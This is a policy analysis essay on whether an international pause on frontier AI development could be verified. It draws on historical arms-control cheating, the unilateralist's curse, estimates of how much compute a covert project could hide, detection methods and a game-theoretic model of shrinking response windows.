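A member government that cheats is protected by its good standing. The worst known case is the Soviet biological weapons programme. When the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was already violating the main provisions, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). A secret 1971 edict had created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and more resistant to treatment. The programme turned 15 disease agents into weapons, including plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus. The Congressional Research Service found that its capabilities far exceeded those of any other known programme.

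Foreign governments had a strong hint in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist from the programme, fled to the West. By then the cheating had gone on for 17 years under the convention. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

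The Soviet programme's backers had mixed motives. Zilinskas thinks that leading biologists wanted money for a backward field and knew that "playing the military card" would get it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the older weapons programme, had to answer colleagues who thought biological weapons were pointless in a nuclear age. Both could point to a supposed secret American programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and the press watched the army destroy the stocks, but the KGB told Soviet scientists that the work was continuing in secret. The United States may have encouraged this belief. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an American deception campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied a hidden programme. Under an AI pause, a government could likewise comply fully and still fail to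 convince its rival, especially if the rival's officials depended on that distrust for their budgets.

Once a government has a record of successful cheating, its later compliance is very hard to prove. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and came very close to a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War of 1991. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq hid the extent of this work from the United States, then concealed parts of it and most of its biological programme for years after the war. Those secrets came out by luck, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but American analysts took missing evidence as a sign of skilful concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed.

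North Korea joined the same treaty in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found that their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. It withdrew in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had detected the problem. Neither diplomacy nor sanctions stopped it. MIRI offers North Korea as a good example of how the world can respond, because most countries imposed crippling sanctions. But if a lone AI project followed the same course, punishing it afterwards would be of little use.

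A government can prepare to break an agreement while still complying with it. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests had no treaty text and no inspections, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. The Soviet Union announced its own return to testing at the end of August 1961 and set off a bomb about a day later. More than 50 explosions followed in about two months, including the largest in history. The Soviet Union must have begun preparing a series that large before it announced its return to testing. An AI developer could do much the same during a pause by assembling data, writing code and planning a training run without starting it.

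### Companies, criminals and lone scientists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, whose production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. Investigators found Chinese factories using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheap. In 2019 researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions then fell sharply. The firms had cheated for several years inside a member state, and were caught because the gas stays in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

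An AI company would have much more to gain than a foam factory. MIRI points out that firms near superintelligence stand to make enormous profits but would not have to pay for a disaster that killed everyone. Some developers also believe somebody will build superintelligence regardless. According to MIRI, Elon Musk has indicated that this is why he takes part.

A company needs its government's tolerance, though, because the police can reach its chips, power supply and offices. It also needs its staff to keep quiet. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 opinion piece opposed to a pause, reports that thousands of AI company employees had just signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A firm that hired from this group would have trouble finding enough people willing to hide an illegal training run. Government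 protection would make secrecy easier, but the project would then be, in effect, a secret state programme owned by a company.

Criminals could use advanced AI for crimes such as fraud and extortion, and they have no reputation to protect. The cost of training is the main thing holding them back. Stealing a model or misusing a public one would be far easier for them than building an AGI. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already attacked Taiwanese government websites with a hacking program built on a freely available model.

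The case of He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, shows what one determined scientist can do when the equipment is cheap. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade such pregnancies, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 had called the idea irresponsible. A journalist found the project in a public register of clinical trials just before he announced it. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had raised the alarm publicly. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His case is a weak guide to training an AGI, which takes far more equipment, but it would be a better one if algorithms became efficient enough for a small laboratory to do the training.

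### Why the least careful carry on

He seems to have believed that he was doing good, and a pause would be vulnerable to people like that. Cautious actors will mostly comply, so those who break the pause will mostly be people who think the danger is small or don't care about it. They have little reason to spend time on precautions, so a lone project is likely to be riskier than the average project before the pause.

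Suppose the true risk of a lone advance is 50 percent, and ten governments estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that each breaks the pause if its estimate is below 34 percent, the threshold in Gan's baseline game. Each government then has a 5.5 percent chance of breaking the pause, and the chance that at least one does is 43 percent. Although the governments as a group judged the risk correctly, those that break out will on average put it at about 30 percent, and they'll take precautions suited to a much safer technology.

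Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this effect the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), they imagine N actors who can each take some step alone, and who all want to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the step's true value, V, so each makes an estimate with a random error. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is

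P = 1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. Take a harmful step whose value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero. A single actor misjudges it 16 percent of the time. With four actors the chance that someone goes ahead is 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. The average estimate gets more accurate as the group grows, but the decision depends on the most optimistic one.

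Joseph Rotblat's story, told in the same paper, shows how a careful person can end up in this position. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might allow a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Some careful people would likewise break a pause because they feared that somebody worse was about to.

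The same arithmetic works for any reason to defect. If each of 10 independent actors has a 5 percent chance of breaking a pause, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent.

If each of 20 actors independently has a 5 percent chance of breaking the pause, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If the 5 percent applies to each year separately, the chance that at least one of ten actors breaks it within ten years is over 99 percent.

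Real actors are not independent, a point acknowledged in the notes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). They read the same research and react to the same crises. Suppose each of ten actors has a 32 percent chance of defecting if a crisis occurs and a 2 percent chance otherwise, and the chance of a crisis is 10 percent. The average chance of defecting is still 5 percent. The chance of at least one defector falls from 40 to 26 percent, but the chance of three or more rises from about 1 to 7 percent. Shared causes make a lone project less likely and a general collapse more likely. One defection can also cause others. MIRI expects that countries with their own hardware might abandon the agreement if they doubted that anyone could stop the first defector.

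Actors are also very unequal. A 5 percent chance that a small state defects adds little danger if it has no chips. If only the United States and China could get far, and each had a 5 percent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one would defect is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 percent. This is a good reason to focus a pause on the few actors with large amounts of compute, but the number of capable actors grows as hardware spreads and algorithms improve.

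To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people hold back from acting alone, for example by accepting a majority vote. Actors can also demand a wider margin before they trust their own judgement. In the paper's example with four actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. This advice assumes good will, so it won't restrain somebody who wants power or money. A treaty has to threaten or detect such people.

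*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting without permission has usually helped the world. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. They note that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and that many scientific advances began with dissidents. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The historical average is also a poor guide for AGI, because a society can recover from most bad experiments but might not recover from this one. The objection is stronger against a pause that lasts too long. The curse also applies when a single actor can block something good, and under MIRI's unanimity rule either founding power could block a change to the limits that the other thought safe.

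### Why some agreements hold

Scientists and governments have also kept difficult promises. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming. It was short, and most of the participants were in the same profession. It also did not restrain the Soviet programme, which was then developing the same technology for weapons.

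States have stayed within limits for longer when cheating was easy to see. The Washington and London naval treaties restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, even though neither provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could find it. By contrast, factories could switch from making commercial aircraft to making bombers, and the great powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

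Coe and Vaynman explain the difference with a model of one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. A deal without inspections can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the work when it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding arms spending or war. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than without it once the deal had collapsed, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight on the next round. The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose by exposure, and the right side is the temptation.

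The rival needs better monitoring when a cheater could succeed faster. Suppose, for example, that the attempt costs nothing and G is five times S. If secret work has a 5 percent chance of success per round, the rival needs only a 21 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15 percent, the rival needs a 71 percent chance of detecting it.

Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but they may also learn things that would help in a war. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare. Iraq obstructed inspections even after suspending its weapons programmes because the office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam, and because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

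Negotiators can sometimes get round the problem. Satellites let the superpowers count missile silos without entering each other's territory, which made the first strategic arms agreement possible in 1972. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could easily miss. The United States initially proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the idea alarmed both sides and they settled on much narrower inspections. The United States also devised a sensor for use at a missile factory, which could recognise a banned type of missile without revealing the design of the others.

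These agreements succeeded, but they were not permanent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the 1987 treaty among several that countries have since abandoned, and Russia suspended the transparency measures of New START in 2023. The 1987 treaty still lasted about three decades, which is longer than most current proposals would require an AI pause to last.

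The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more disputed. The Washington Free Beacon treats it as the main argument against a similar treaty for AI, because four countries have joined the original five nuclear powers. Three of the four, India, Pakistan and Israel, never signed the treaty, so they are better evidence that some countries will stay out than that members will break their promises. The total is also lower than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The article credits this restraint mostly to American protection, which made nuclear weapons unnecessary for allies. If that is right, countries in an AI pause will want to know who would defend them if another country broke it, and inspections alone won't satisfy them.

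### What carries over to AI

AI combines features of the easy and the hard cases. Large data centres are more like battleships than germ laboratories because they are expensive, take time to build and use a lot of electricity. But an outside observer can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, just as an interwar observer couldn't tell what an aircraft factory would make next year. A forbidden training run also leaves nothing for an atmospheric station to detect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

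Inspections would also risk exposing a lot of information. One data centre may hold a company's model weights, its customers' records and military work, so the trade-off that blocked agreement with Iraq could be severe here too. A device like the missile-factory sensor would help greatly. MIRI's draft starts with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, with the aim of developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish training from use.

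In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the required chance of detection also rises as AI approaches AGI, because each round of secret work becomes more likely to succeed. A pause at low capability is therefore easier to police, and a pause just short of AGI might need monitoring that no government would accept.

A secret AGI would also be more useful than a secret germ weapon. The Soviet Union could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having, whereas the owner of a hidden AGI could immediately use it for research, hacking or military planning. Insiders exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. An AI project would have insiders too, but fewer people would need to know about it as its systems took over more of the research.

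## What a lone project would need and whether it could be hidden

A lone project is harder for others to notice if it needs fewer chips, buildings and people. Secrecy matters to a pause member that cheats and to a smaller actor that hopes to finish before anybody steps in, but a superpower that leaves the pause openly has little use for it.

### What 10,000 chips could do

Suppose a project has a secret site with 10,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit for comparing stocks of different chips. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the peak is more realistic. Over a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the site would perform

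10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about six times the computing power that the research institute Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, and about a quarter of its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. GPT-6 Astra would be harder to match. Even if its 100,000 or more chips were no faster than H100s, a site a tenth of the size would need at least 40 to 60 months to repeat the training. If Astra's data centre used newer chips, the site would need even longer.

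The calculation also overstates what the project could train, because it assumes that every chip is used for a single training run for the whole year. A real developer uses a lot of computing power on experiments to find out what is worth training, and needs more to run the finished model.

Few governments would find the cost prohibitive. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the whole stock would cost a little over $300 million. It would draw about 10 megawatts, or $9 million of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A rich drug cartel could afford that, and one critic of MIRI's draft treaty names cartels as an example of who might try. The draft's defenders reply that a cartel would struggle to get the chips and the expertise, because treaty members would crack down on smuggling and few people know how to do frontier work.

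MIRI set its three training limits far below the scale of such a site. Its draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, groups of chips would reach the three limits in these times:

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
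| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The 16-chip limit works well against training a new model, because 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level. It works less well against improving an existing model, because someone with the same legal set of chips could pass the limit for that in six months.

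MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and says it chose low limits because limits set too high could do enormous harm. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than the draft would allow. Other proposals are much looser. Two of those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the 10,000-chip site would need eight years to reach. But both would require a licence for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so a secret site of that size would break the rules within a month.

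### Existing models and the people to improve them

A project that gets hold of a frontier model's weights can skip most of the training. Someone who copied Astra's weights would have the result of its whole training run, and the owner might not notice the theft because the original would still be there. The thief could then train the model further, which is why the 10²³ limit matters so much. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass that limit in several hours.

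A government that cheats can use its own companies' models, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so many defectors would not need to steal anything. Theft matters most for a country or group that is well behind when the pause begins.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list securing model weights against theft among the tasks that must start early. They also want the weights kept secure during an agreement, because inspectors can monitor how a model is used only if they know where every copy is. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, connections out of data centres would be so slow that sending a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures cannot recover a model that leaked before the pause.

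Stealing the weights of a frontier model lets a project catch up with the frontier, but it then has to make advances that nobody has made before. Even if the model does the research, the project has to divide its hidden chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training new models. How much this matters depends on how advanced AI was when the pause halted development. If the stolen model is almost an AGI, a modest amount of further work may be enough.

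The project also needs people who can do that work. Supporters of MIRI's draft have estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier progress. One supporter's gut estimate is that if the best 500 stopped, better algorithms would arrive at about a third of the present rate. If that is roughly right, inspectors could keep track of the critical people by name, and would have good reason to ask questions if several of them took vaguely described government jobs in the same town. This approach assumes that humans still do most of the research, which becomes less true with each generation of models.

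### Better algorithms make a hidden stock more valuable

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The difference between 5 and 14 months becomes huge over several years. The table shows how much a fixed stock of chips would gain from algorithmic progress in five years, at the historical rate and if a pause cut that rate to a third.

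| Compute needed halves every | Gain in five years | Gain at a third of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 20 times | 2.7 times |
| 8 months | 180 times | 5.7 times |
| 5 months | 4,100 times | 16 times |

At the central estimate of research progress, 10,000 hidden chips would do as much work after five years as 1.8 million would at the start. If research moved at a third of that pace, they would do the work of 57,000. Slowing research could therefore weaken a secret project as much as finding most of its chips.

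A small project might gain less than these figures imply even without any slowdown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations from the same period on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in all, or at most 1.5 times a year. The paper attributes most of the remaining progress to methods that help more as training gets bigger. At 1.5 times a year, the hidden stock would become about eight times as valuable in five years. Relying on this lower rate would be risky, since a project with 10,000 chips is small only by the standards of today's leading companies.

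Whether a pause would slow the growth depends mostly on how well governments can restrict research. Fewer large training runs would probably reduce the money and people in AI research, but chip limits alone would leave a lot of research untouched. Early work cited by supporters of MIRI's draft found that about two thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two thirds used under 10²² FLOP for their experiments. The draft therefore restricts research too, though its supporters admit that they have not yet settled how to define the banned research or how to verify that it has stopped.

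The proposed answer to the problem of small experiments is to inspect larger training runs. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so a developer has to test them at scale. For training above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved methods. A secret project could still try out ideas in small models, but it would have to test them at scale on its own hidden chips.

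Plan A treats research very differently. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says companies should publish basically everything about how they train their models. This would help outsiders catch unsafe practices and help safety research, but it would also give a secret project nearly everything the legitimate ones learned. The plan's forecasters say this is a main reason they would raise capability by adding computing power, which a secret project can't copy, instead of by finding better algorithms.

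### What inspectors look for

Inspectors have to keep known chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips reach monitored sites, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could do the first two with today's technology, or something close to it, even if dangerous training came to need much less compute. If inspectors are not sure what a known data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. If inspectors cannot track new chips, governments can halt production, because so few factories are involved. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present.

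Checking known chips takes more than counting them. In the method described by *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network record what passes between the chips. The operator commits in advance to a record of what each chip did, and inspectors pick entries at random and repeat the calculations on isolated computers. A sample can be small and still be effective. Suppose a government with a million declared chips secretly puts 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, on a forbidden training run and records the work as something else. If inspectors repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces of work, and can always tell a false entry, their chance of catching at least one is

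1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler measure. Inspectors could divide chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the data that flows between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires far more traffic. They warn that most of the methods in their 2024 review needed years of development. Until the technology is ready, governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in their most sensitive data centres.

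Hidden chips are harder to check because inspectors have no list to sample from. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracing chips from the factory over searching for covert data centres, which they expect to be difficult to spot. The supply chain, by contrast, is narrow and leaves sales records. Tracing works best for chips made after an agreement starts. For older chips, inspectors have to reconstruct who bought what.

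Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. But an inspector cannot locate a chip just by knowing who owns it. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only the largest and most visible, accounted for 15 percent of the chips.

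Physical searches can fill some of the gap. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is the best clue from above. The clue gets weaker as the site gets smaller:

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Steady power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
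| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small number, but the result is consistent with smaller sites having less cooling equipment to spot. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a government can keep them out of its airspace, and they can photograph only the outside of a building.

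Power records provide a separate check, if the utility hands them over. Most buildings use less electricity at night, while a data centre uses about the same amount all day. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 10 megawatts therefore gives inspectors a reason to visit a site but doesn't show what the site is used for. Combining power records with overhead imagery helps, because a building that looks ordinary from the air may still have unusual electricity use.

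A site with 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians, suppliers and technicians, and any of them might reveal a project that instruments had missed. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both can reveal what kind of research is going on, which satellites cannot. MIRI's supporters would also place auditors inside companies that used to develop AI. OpenAI, for example, might become a firm that only builds products on existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors checking that it stays that way. The supporters point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Such auditors would make it hard for a company to cheat alone, but they would see little of a project that its government ran elsewhere.

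### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, if nobody is trying to hide them, sites larger than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and smaller ones are much harder to find. They conclude that a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. Based on the chips that nobody can trace, they put the upper bound on the largest hidden cluster at roughly a million.

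Both figures are uncertain. The 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not investigated deliberate concealment in much depth, and they leave out consumer graphics cards, so a determined government might do better than they suppose, though these gaps do not show that it is likely to.

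Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. If a project were spread over ten small sites, each would be less conspicuous from the air, but there would be more sites for inspectors to find. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one, and the first discovery would probably lead to others.

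The AI Futures Project is more confident. Rodriguez and Cox report its view that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments can declare to one another. The initial equipment for verifying their use would cost less than $10 billion. Epoch's 15 percent does not contradict this, because Epoch worked from public sources, while Plan A relies on two governments that can demand customer records from chipmakers and send in inspectors.

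Plan A assumes that 1.5 percent of chips would stay hidden, or about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million. One supporter of MIRI's treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would slip through, a range that includes Plan A's figure. If the 300,000 were H100s, they could in a year perform more than seven times the computation that went into Grok 4. The confidence behind Plan A therefore comes from a belief that the chips inspectors missed would be too few to win with, rather than a belief that inspectors would find nearly all of them.

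In the plan's account, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them working on AI research. One reader could not see why the project should take more than ten years, when an open race in the scenario's alternative reaches superintelligence about a year after the slowdown takes hold. A forecaster from the team answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the secret project would have far less of it.

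A rough calculation shows what this answer depends on. Suppose the remaining work equals one year's output of the 100 million research chips. The secret project has a 200th of that, so with fixed algorithms it would need 200 years. If the compute required for the same result halves every h years, the time T falls to

T = h × log₂(1 + 200 × ln 2 ÷ h).

With a halving time of 8 months, the project would need about five years, or about twelve if progress were a third as fast. These figures are not forecasts, because the formula ignores the new algorithms that the open race would have discovered in that final year and assumes that time can make up for missing chips. But they suggest that Plan A's estimate of more than a decade holds only if the secret project's algorithms improve much more slowly than they have in the past. Such slow improvement is harder to count on under a plan that publishes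 its research.

The longer a covert project takes, the more likely it also is to be detected. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the plan's argument that such a project must both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and that the chance of this is "less than 10% in this particular scenario". Suppose inspectors have a 15 percent chance of finding the project each year. Its chance of staying hidden for ten years would be 20 percent, so even with a 50 percent chance of progressing fast enough, its overall chance of success would be 10 percent. If it needed only five years, its chance of staying hidden would be 44 percent and, with the same chance of progressing fast enough, its overall chance would be 22 percent.

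The commenter thinks the plan underrates China's motive to cheat. China could benefit just from slowing the Americans, so it might gain from signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project never won. This is a good reason to expect cheating, but it doesn't make the cheating more likely to succeed.

The forecasters limited their estimate to "this particular scenario", Plan A, in which the United States makes only good decisions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Legitimate development also continues under a rising ceiling in Plan A, so the hidden chips become a shrinking share of the total. The forecasters say that they disagreed among themselves about secret projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain. Kokotajlo has noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain one if governments had dismantled the chip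 supply chain. Under a full halt like MIRI's, a secret project's rivals would have stopped improving their models, so it could win at a pace that would leave it hopelessly behind in Plan A.

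## Why the time left to answer a secret advance shrinks during a pause

During a full halt, a secret project's catch-up time is how long it would need to reach the level where the leader stopped. The response window is the part of that time in which other countries can still discover the project and restart their own work before it overtakes them. In Gan's model, this window shrinks every month, even if everyone complies.

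### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The follower in Gan's model makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, so a follower that is G behind advances at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

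If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

This reaches zero at the catch-up time,

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is six months behind. To keep pace before the halt, it must have been advancing by about 16.6 units a month. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2 percent, diffusion supplies 13.2 of those units and the follower's own research supplies 3.4. In the first six months after the halt, the follower closes 69 units. Because less is left to copy, diffusion has by then dropped to about 4 units a month, and the last 31 units take another six months. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, whereas it would have needed six if all its progress had come from its own research.

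The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much diffusion would make them consistent. The simple formula gives diffusion equal to 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, and the full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81 percent. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent.

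### A year or two into the pause

Now suppose both countries comply for a year. Neither has improved its model, so the gap is still 100 units. But Gan assumes that each country's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, four times the compute only doubles research speed. The follower could therefore do its own research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two.

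A secret programme that started after a year would therefore get 6.8 units a month from its own research instead of 3.4. It would catch up in 8.2 months by the simple formula and 8.6 months by the full model. A programme that started after two years would take 5.1 and 5.7 months respectively. An observer who compared the two countries' best models would see no change.

Inspections that were fast enough at the start of a pause can later become too slow. If a secret programme starts on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and inspectors take ten months to notice it, the leader can still restart in time. If the programme starts a year later, the leader would already have lost its lead by the time inspectors notice. In general, the leader stays ahead if detecting the programme and restarting take less time in total than the follower needs to catch up, or if the pause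 ends before the follower catches up.

### Monitoring that both sides would pay for

Faster detection costs money, and a country will join an agreement only if monitoring costs less than it gains from the pause. In Gan's baseline, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, their chance of doing so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in a race, so cheating doesn't pay if

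e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring.

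| Month of pause | Response window, months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying for them would leave both countries worse off than racing.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret programme has only a 32 percent chance of being discovered within the window, so a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government with Gan's payoffs would not try it, because the chance of ending up in a race narrowly outweighs the prize. A government that thought AI less dangerous, or valued control more, might well try and would probably succeed. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent for a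 breakout that starts on the first day would take ln(10) ÷ 12 = 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. Even if both paid their maximum, a breakout would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the baseline, a country that discovers cheating gains 1.2 in strategic value by restarting and loses 0.8 through extra cost and danger, so it restarts. If it believed the much higher risks in Gan's simulation of AI development, it would rather stay paused and let the cheater go ahead. Its threat would become believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research had made a race survivable, and the agreement would then hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carried a lower risk, such as 25 percent, the country that discovered cheating would restart at once, but the pause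 would be worth so little that the agreement would hold only until month 0.1.

### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
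| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could expect 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41 percent of its progress from diffusion, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has equal compute and gets nothing from diffusion | Never holds |
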